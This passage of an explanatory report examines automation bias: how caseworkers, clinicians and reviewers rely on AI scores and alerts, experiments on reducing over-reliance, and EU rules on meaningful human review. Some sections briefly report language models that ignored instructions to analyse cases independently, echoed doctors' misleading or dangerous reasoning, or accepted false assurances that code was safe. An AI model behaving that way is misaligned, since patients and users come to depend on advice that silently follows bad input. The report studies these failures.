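The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they got it, but afterwards they chose more of the high-risk ones. The share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among reports that the correct score would have placed in the supervisor-approval group.

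Workers also often departed from incorrect scores. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all reports the tool placed in the supervisor-approval group, but only 57% of those it placed there by mistake. Many of these judgments appear to have been sound. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of the families whose score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the others.

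This is good evidence that professionals do not automatically defer to a score, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a faulty one. A worker who formed a view from the call and barely looked at the score would produce much the same pattern, because the call and the correct score both reflect the family's situation. The workers also do not seem to have realised that the tool had a fault, even though many made good decisions despite it. Apart from the highest scores, they did not clearly correct scores that were too high.

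The corrected score is also an imperfect standard, because it is only the prediction the algorithm was meant to make. Most of the wrong scores were close to the corrected ones. Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody visited the families whose reports the workers closed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that working conditions helped. The workers could hear the call and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so workers who joined later might do less well. The tool did not list the facts behind its score. With such a list, workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have assumed they didn't need to check the records themselves.

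### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings about the drugs they prescribe, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. But the override rate depends heavily on the type of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital that sorts its alerts into mandatory ones, warnings and reminders. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes may affect how the body processes certain painkillers.

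| Type of alert | Number of alerts | Share that clinicians overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 101,492 | 98.9% |
| Prescription review: reminders | 52,146 | 99.0% |
| Prescription review: warnings | 68,341 | 45.8% |
| Prescription review: mandatory | 3,427 | 3.1% |
| Genes and painkillers | 2,361 | 37.4% |

In the table, an alert from the prescription review system counts as overridden if it did not stop the prescription. Clinicians overrode 67% of these alerts across all three levels, but the rate at each level differed considerably from this overall figure.

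The usual explanation for high rates is alert fatigue. Ray and Wilson (2026) define it as dismissing alerts because they are too numerous or irrelevant, but add that the criteria for identifying it are poorly defined. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes how it may develop. A clinician who sees a few alerts considers each one, but as the number grows, dismissing them becomes a habit and a serious warning gets no more thought than a trivial one. The review cites a study in Britain's National Health Service in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study used self-reports from a single point in time, so it cannot show that the alerts caused the difference.

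The painkiller data suggest that clinicians were responding to the patient's history, not just dismissing alerts out of habit. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug could tolerate it, though that could be wrong in some cases. Emergency departments overrode 4% of these alerts, while family and internal medicine overrode 52%.

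Sepsis alerts show how poor accuracy alone can produce a high override rate. Sánchez describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had already installed. Across 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time, though the other 12% could include patients who urgently needed treatment. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so a doctor who relied on the absence of an alert would have made omission errors, which override rates don't record.

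Interviews show why clinicians dismiss sepsis alerts, though not how often. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians dismissed alerts that contradicted their own assessment, interrupted urgent care or concerned a patient they were already evaluating for sepsis, in which case even an accurate alert may be useless. Hospital doctors in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or learned anything new from them.

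The override rate alone cannot show whether clinicians override alerts out of fatigue or good judgment, so a hospital has to look at how they respond to correct alerts. Making more alerts mandatory would lower the rate in either case, but it would help patients only if those alerts were accurate enough.

### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people lose skills when a machine does the work. A study of colonoscopy in Poland is the most direct evidence that this may happen with AI in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Sánchez reports that in randomised trials, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another.

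Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

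But other things may have changed along with the AI. As Sánchez points out, the researchers did not randomise anyone, and a difference between two three-month periods could reflect the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients. For example, if doctors began to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have ruled out some of these explanations.

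Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have paid less attention when they knew the AI was off, or organisational changes may have played a part. Three months of data are not enough to tell a lapse of attention from a lost skill. The lapse might disappear within weeks if a centre stopped using AI, while the skill would take practice to recover.

The loss also has to be weighed against the gains. Suppose detection rises by 8.8 percentage points when doctors use AI, as in the less favourable of the two trials, and falls by 6 when they work without it. Patients as a group would then benefit if doctors used AI in more than about 40% of procedures. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals, and doctors who have become less attentive might gain less from AI than those in the trials did. A patient whose doctor works without AI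 that day would still be worse off. The trials also did not measure whether finding more adenomas led to fewer cancers.

### Two investigated cases

Journalists, courts and governments investigate individual decisions when something seems to have gone badly wrong. These investigations can show that a safeguard failed, and sometimes how, but not how often that happens, because nobody investigates the thousands of decisions that caused no complaint. They also seldom show what people would have decided without the software.

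ProPublica's 2023 investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees of the US health insurer. It reported that Cigna's software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

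Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It denied that the software uses AI and said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. Patients in California sued, alleging that Cigna had denied claims without the individual review by a doctor that state law requires.

If the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the 300,000 denials, as reported, they spent about 100 hours in total. Ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures could not have represented a judgment about each patient. That would be a failure of oversight even if many of the denials were correct under the patients' policies. The timings do not show how many were wrong. Finding out would require reviewing a random sample of the denied claims, including those that patients never appealed.

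Much less is known about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children in February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that includes AI, and hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

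Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if a person approved the target, that would not show they had the time or information to question it.

The reported causes would also point to different failures. If an old database still listed the school as a military site, a careful officer with no other source could have approved the strike without automation bias. If officers followed the system despite a warning, that would be a commission error. If the pace of 1,000 targets a day left no time to look for contrary evidence, the responsibility would lie largely with those who set the pace. The public evidence does not yet show which of these happened, or whether several did.

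## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

If staff accept too many wrong AI suggestions, their organisation can change when they see the suggestions, what appears next to them, how it trains and rewards staff, or which cases it sends them. Researchers have tried several of these remedies, usually on online volunteers doing tasks that need no expertise. A useful remedy leads people to reject more wrong suggestions without rejecting too many right ones, so an experiment has to measure both.

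### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgment and makes a person think before continuing. Doctors and pilots used such steps before AI, for example checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In one common version for AI, people decide before they see the suggestion, so they have to look at the evidence themselves, and they notice if the AI disagrees.

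*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online volunteers. For each photographed meal, volunteers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, volunteers had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion and explanation.

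| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but volunteers with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three designs gave similar results, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than a 30-second wait.

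Volunteers found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chose its software by asking staff which version they preferred could therefore end up with the less safe one. With the forcing designs, the share of volunteers who followed the AI's errors fell from 77% to 57% among those who said they enjoyed demanding thinking. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

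### Why rejecting more advice can make decisions worse

Forcing barely changed accuracy over all the meals, so it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. For the averages in the table to hold, volunteers must have been right on about 72% of the other meals when they saw the suggestion at once, and on about 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing therefore gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 where it was right:

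0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5 = +1 point.

If the AI had been wrong on only 5% of the meals, the same changes would have lowered accuracy by 3.8 points (0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 5). The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but a remedy that works in an experiment with many AI errors could do harm in a workplace with few.

The break-even condition explains this. When the AI makes fewer errors, the share of errors a reviewer corrects must be a larger multiple of the share of right suggestions the reviewer spoils. The reviewer in the earlier example corrects 40% of wrong suggestions and spoils 5% of right ones, using an AI that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If a stern warning makes this reviewer one and a half times as likely to reject any suggestion, right or wrong, the reviewer will correct 60 errors instead of 40 but spoil an average of 67.5 right suggestions instead of 45. Over-reliance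 falls by a third, from 60 accepted errors to 40, but the average number of correct final decisions also falls, from 895 to 892.5.

The warning would look successful if researchers counted only the wrong suggestions that people accepted. To raise accuracy, a remedy has to make people better at telling good advice from bad, or make them more sceptical only where errors are common.

### Doctors who answer first

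It is unclear whether doctors do better when they decide before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors in the United States worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers customised for diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors either to use the AI from the start or to answer first. Doctors who used it from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion.

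The 3-point difference between doctors who answered first and those who used the AI from the start could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first also took slightly longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631), though this too could be due to chance.

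The AI in this trial usually gave good advice, and on its own it scored at least as high as the doctors. The trial therefore shows what doctors may lose by deciding first when the advice is good, but it provides little evidence on whether deciding first protects them from bad advice. Other evidence on that question is mixed. Deciding first seemed to help doctors in the skin-condition study but did little to protect Pesapane's radiologists. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists who made their own diagnosis first still sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one.

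Doctors may also make too little use of good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors with AI support named the right kidney diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it. The AI's advice rarely led doctors to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so the doctors seem to have missed far more correct diagnoses by passing over its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. Making them more sceptical of the AI would therefore have addressed the smaller source of error.

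### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

Asking doctors to decide first creates another risk if the software passes their answer to the AI. In their trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis followed the doctor's answer anyway.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how an expert's reasoning changes AI diagnoses, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then made a second list after receiving an expert's reasoning. The share of lists with at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. A doctor who shares their reasoning with an AI might therefore mistake its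 list for independent confirmation, when the AI is partly repeating what the doctor wrote.

When the researchers supplied misleading reasoning that left out the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while the most resistant configuration showed none. Models also repeated harmful next steps from the misleading reasoning, including an average of 32.1% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5.3%.

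Telling three of the models that the clinician was unsure also recovered the accuracy they had lost. A simpler precaution would be to have the software generate and save the AI's opinion before it receives the doctor's. The doctor could still decide before seeing the AI's opinion, and the two opinions would be independent.

### Questions about the AI's plan

Some forcing functions show the AI's work immediately but make people answer questions about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 online participants review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers had put errors into three of the five. Before judging the work, one group identified assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

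The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not the group given no questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of judging the work correctly than people given no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but these results do not establish that doing so is better than asking nothing.

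The questions did not noticeably increase the effort participants reported. Doing both exercises worked no better than doing one. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful but did worse with them, and the meal experiment found a similar mismatch between people's opinions of a remedy and its effect.

### Explanations

Explanations can help people spot an AI's mistakes, but they can also give people a reason to agree with it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020), online workers either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people used each version of the AI, which was roughly as accurate as they were.

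On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% when they also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person worked no better overall than those the AI generated, so the problem was not only the quality of the explanations.

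The book reviews were an exception, because explanations helped people there when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after noticing some obvious mistakes. Participants found out after each answer whether it was right, but recruiters and caseworkers seldom get that feedback.

Explanations reduce over-reliance more when they make the AI's answers easier to check, as the cost-of-checking model predicts. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this by asking online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. For some of the 340 people in the main experiment, it also highlighted its route, which crossed a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

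Highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in easy or medium mazes, but reduced it in the hardest ones, where finding the route unaided took the most effort. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information, but were tedious to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried that version.

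These mazes were an ideal case because the explanation for every wrong answer revealed the error. A benefits system that shows the payslip behind an income figure may come close, but a list of the factors behind a prediction of reoffending does not, because a judge can't use it to check whether the prediction is right. In the clinical studies, heatmaps helped Pesapane's radiologists, but explanations did not help clinicians recognise a biased AI.

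Citing sources may also make an AI's answers easier to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers, and were more confident in their own, when the model listed its sources. The benefit presumably depends on whether people open the sources and whether the sources support the answer.

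### Does transparency increase over-reliance?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, concluded that it can. They asked 200 online participants to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

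Participants who found the AI more transparent more often changed correct answers to follow wrong advice. They also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following wrong advice more often. But among people with similar trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent followed wrong advice less often. Matschak and colleagues infer that transparency helps people judge advice but also makes them trust it too much, and that the harm outweighed the benefit in this experiment.

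The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The study randomised whether people saw explanations, not how transparent they found the AI. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up correct answers was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI after finishing the task, so those who had followed it may have rated it more favourably. The study supports the view that explanations can create unearned trust, but does not show that adding them made decisions worse.

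### Displayed confidence

People could use a confidence score to decide which suggestions to check. The score helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that suggestions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the language model's scores were poorly calibrated, and the researchers had to correct them before showing them to participants.

Everyone who received advice in that experiment saw a confidence score, so we can't tell from it how much the scores contributed. One of the ordinary designs tested by Buçinca and colleagues showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and people did no better with it than with an explanation alone. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that neither explanations nor confidence scores had a significant average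 effect on how well people and AI performed together.

An average effect near zero can hide benefits in some tasks and harm in others. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that automation bias tends to increase when people receive no information about the system's confidence in each case, and when the system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's analysis. Even a calibrated confidence score gives little warning of mistakes that receive high scores, and it may make people less likely to look for them.

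### Sending only some cases to a person

An organisation can also use confidence to decide which cases a person reviews. The beer reviews show what this might achieve. The AI was wrong on 8 of 50 reviews, and 7 of those errors fell in the half where its confidence was lower:

| | Right | Wrong | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 less confident suggestions | 18 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 25 more confident suggestions | 24 | 1 | 24 |

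A reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong suggestions and spoils 5% of right ones is 8 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to spoil a right one, and would therefore improve the less confident half of the suggestions and worsen the other half. Reviewing all 50 suggestions would correct 3.2 errors and spoil 2.1 right answers on average, a net gain of 1.1. Reviewing only the less confident half would correct 2.8 errors and spoil 0.9 right answers, a net gain of 1.9 from half as many reviews.

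Bansal and colleagues did not test this calculation, which assumes that the reviewer does equally well in both halves. But cases that are uncertain for an AI may also be hard for people. The main drawback is that nobody looks at the eighth error. In breast screening, that error could be a missed cancer, the risk in the trial where no radiologist read the exams that AI had rated low-risk.

Disagreement can serve the same purpose. In the GEMINI study, the AI's opinion only triggered a second look. This kept the first readings independent and limited the extra work, but the AI saved no time on the first readings.

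### Warnings and training

Wrong advice can influence people even after a warning, as it did the students in Skitka's experiment and the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's. Neither experiment shows how people would have behaved without a warning, but the warnings did not eliminate over-reliance.

The evidence on longer training has the same gap. In the trial in Pakistan, wrong advice still lowered trained doctors' scores, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

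Practising on wrong AI suggestions seems more promising than being told about them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends simulations in which clinicians receive deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends a pause whenever the advice conflicts with what clinicians see at the bedside, but it tests neither measure.

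The maze experiments suggest that a short practice session would not be enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants practice rounds with AI mistakes and immediate feedback on their answers, but many still accepted wrong suggestions afterwards. A better test of training would randomly assign professionals to receive it or not, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice some months later. Organisations can similarly deliberately insert errors at work to check whether reviewers still catch mistakes.

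### Rewards and personal accountability

People check more carefully when they have more to gain from being right. In one of the hard-maze experiments, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they relied less on wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. The researchers could pay for each correct answer because they knew all the answers, whereas an employer often learns of an error late or never.

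Accountability at work usually means having to answer for a decision. The evidence that this reduces over-reliance is weaker. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. In the car-price experiment, people who held the AI more responsible gave up correct answers more often, but this is only a correlation. Matschak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify accepting the AI's advice.

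The effect of requiring staff to justify their decisions probably depends on which decisions they have to justify. If they have to justify only overrides, accepting the AI's suggestion becomes the easier choice. If they have to justify every decision, the extra time may outweigh the benefit of fewer errors, and they may simply copy the AI's explanation.

### What the AI system can do

An AI can apply several of these remedies itself. It can state how uncertain it is, present evidence against its own suggestion, or wait for the user to make a first judgment, as in the forcing experiments. Miller has proposed going further with "evaluative AI", which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes as giving the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Users of such a system would have no single answer to accept.

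Bansal and colleagues tested an AI that varied its explanations with its confidence. When it was unsure whether a review was positive, for example, it highlighted the most positive and the most negative passages. When it was confident, it highlighted only the passages that supported its answer. This made people agree less with its uncertain suggestions, which included most of its errors. But doubting a suggestion helps only if the person can then find the right answer, and participants did not become significantly more accurate.

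Jovchevski and colleagues propose two related tools that make it harder for users to accept advice without thinking. "Reflection machines" prompt users to reconsider their reasoning, and "defeaters" give them reasons to doubt a recommendation. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment with either tool.

Telling an AI to behave in a certain way does not guarantee that it will. GPT-4 did not reliably follow the instruction to analyse cases independently of the doctor. In *Trusting the Tool*, language models reviewed software using another program's findings, some of them false, and instructions did not reliably stop the models from accepting false assurances that the code was safe. Checking each claim in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, while a second model gained less and possibly nothing. The reviewers were AI models rather than people, but the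 result suggests that developers should build safeguards into the sequence of steps instead of relying on the prompt.

Some AI companies have made supporting users' own judgment a general aim for their models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists human agency among five values that guide how its models should behave. In its constitution for its Claude models (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. These documents state the companies' aims but don't show whether a caseworker or doctor catches more errors with such a model. An experiment that gives participants both right and wrong advice could test this.

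### The remedies compared

The table lists the remedies from the strongest evidence to the weakest. None has strong evidence from professionals at work.

| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces over-reliance | Professionals tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that make errors easy to see | Good in hard mazes; mixed in medicine | Radiologists and other clinicians | Many decisions have no answer that is easy to check |
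| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice | Good among volunteers; mixed for deciding first in medicine | Doctors and radiologists | Time, and some lost benefit from right advice |
| Larger rewards for right answers | One maze experiment | None | Employers often don't know the right answer |
| Listing sources | One experiment, with question answering | None | Time to open and read them |
| Sending only uncertain or disputed cases to a person | Indirect, from calculation | Radiologists, in trials of screening | Nobody reviews the AI's confident errors |
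| Evidence against the AI's suggestion | People agreed less, but were no more accurate | None | Rejection of some right advice |
| Displayed confidence | No significant average effect on accuracy | Varied across experiments | May hide confident errors |
| Questions about the AI's assumptions | No clear benefit over asking nothing | None | An extra step in each review |
| Personal accountability | No significant effect when experimenters imposed it | Pilots | Time spent justifying decisions |
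| Warnings and training | Errors persisted, but no comparison with untrained people | Doctors, recruiters and bankers | Staff time, and possibly more rejection of right advice |

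## The right of affected people to human review and to contest a decision

With every remedy tested so far, people still accept some wrong suggestions, and these will lead to wrong decisions about borrowers, jobseekers or patients. The affected person may be the only one who knows that the software used an old address or someone else's debt. EU data protection law lets people demand human review and contest a decision, but mainly when no human took a meaningful part in making it. These rights can therefore depend on whether a professional weighed the software's suggestion or simply followed it.

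### Article 22 step by step

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Choosing which advertisement a person sees generally does not qualify because the effect is too small, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The software need not be AI, so a fixed rule that rejects every applicant below a certain income can also count.

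An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by adding an employee to the process. In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (AP) quotes guidelines from EU regulators that require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". If a bank employee signs every refusal the software proposes and never opens the files, the decisions are still solely automated.

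The GDPR allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, must meet stricter conditions.

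Article 22 and its right to contest no longer apply once a person takes a meaningful part in a decision. Suppose a loan officer studies an applicant's file carefully but still follows a wrong score. The applicant can ask for their data, have errors corrected and complain under other rules, but cannot use Article 22 to demand a second review. In effect, careful review before the decision replaces the right to contest it afterwards. Yet in the clinical experiments, experienced professionals who examined the evidence still accepted a lot of wrong advice.

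### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After it supplied negative information about a woman known in court documents as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

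In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating the score can itself be a decision under Article 22. This is so when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court reasoned that:

- the term "decision" is broad enough to include a score;
- SCHUFA calculated the score automatically;
- the score affected applicants significantly, since the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when it was too low.

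The court also wanted to prevent companies from getting around the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

As a result, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. Any national law that authorises automated decisions must also give people at least the rights to human intervention, to express their view and to challenge the decision. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law met the conditions for an exception.

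The judgment makes automation bias legally relevant, because whether a scoring company falls under Article 22 now depends partly on how its customers' staff use its scores. If loan officers almost always follow the score, it may count as the decision, even if the bank's policy lets them override it, whereas if they often set aside low scores after studying an applicant's accounts, the score is one piece of evidence among others.

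However, a high rate of agreement between officers and the score does not prove over-reliance, because officers might have refused most of the same applicants without seeing it. The CJEU did not ask how banks would have decided without the score. To show that lenders do not draw strongly on its scores, a company would need better evidence than its contracts, such as a record of what officers decided before they saw the score.

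The judgment's reach is less clear when one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision. A welfare agency whose own software scores a claimant can be asked to explain both, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. The main question is then whether the caseworker's involvement was meaningful. The EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one if the person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. It offers this as a description of how oversight works in practice, not as a legal interpretation.

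Regulators and courts have since acted against other automated credit checks. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' sites.

### What makes human review meaningful

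The AP published *Meaningful Human Intervention* as a draft for consultation in March 2025. The AP stresses that the context of each decision matters, and the draft is not a checklist. The table groups the draft's main criteria under four headings, with examples of failure taken or adapted from the AP and the EDPS.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to overrule the software and a practical way to do it | A manager sees that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change the system |
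| Competence | The skill to make the decision without the software, and a general understanding of how it works | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of partner violence |
| Information | The data that the software used and relevant facts that it lacked | Software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer cannot see that the worker had a dentist's appointment |
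| Time | Enough time for the type of decision | Social media moderators have a few seconds to judge each post |

The AP sets no minimum time, because checking a typing error takes less time than judging whether a family is in hardship. But some reviews are clearly too short, such as those by Cigna's doctors, who reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denied claim.

The AP warns that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer, and that asking people for further details can burden them. The order of the information matters too, because a reviewer who first sees the label "potential fraudster" may read everything else in that light. The AP also acknowledges that human reviewers can introduce biases that the software does not have.

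The final guidance, from July 2025, also covers training and the monitoring of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). However, the bail study showed that an override rate is weak evidence of good review.

Reviewers can have formal authority but work for an organisation that does not want them to use it. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but their managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review. The EDPS therefore adds the condition that reviewers should intend to protect the people affected.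 An organisation can influence this intention through its targets, though a regulator would find it hard to verify what an individual reviewer intended.

A review can be meaningful in law and still fail to catch errors, because all these criteria describe the conditions for good review rather than its results. The radiologists who missed cancers that the AI had not marked had the skill, the images and the authority to disagree with it.

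Drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands after it deactivated their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, and a district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the staff's involvement was little more than a purely symbolic act, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. An organisation that relies on human review may therefore have to prove that the review was real.

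The AP raised a similar problem in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checks. The AP was concerned that the Dutch tax authority did not always provide meaningful human review after selection, or could not yet show that it did.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions in which it found no human review. A French human rights organisation had passed complaints from 171 French drivers to France's data protection authority, and the AP took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

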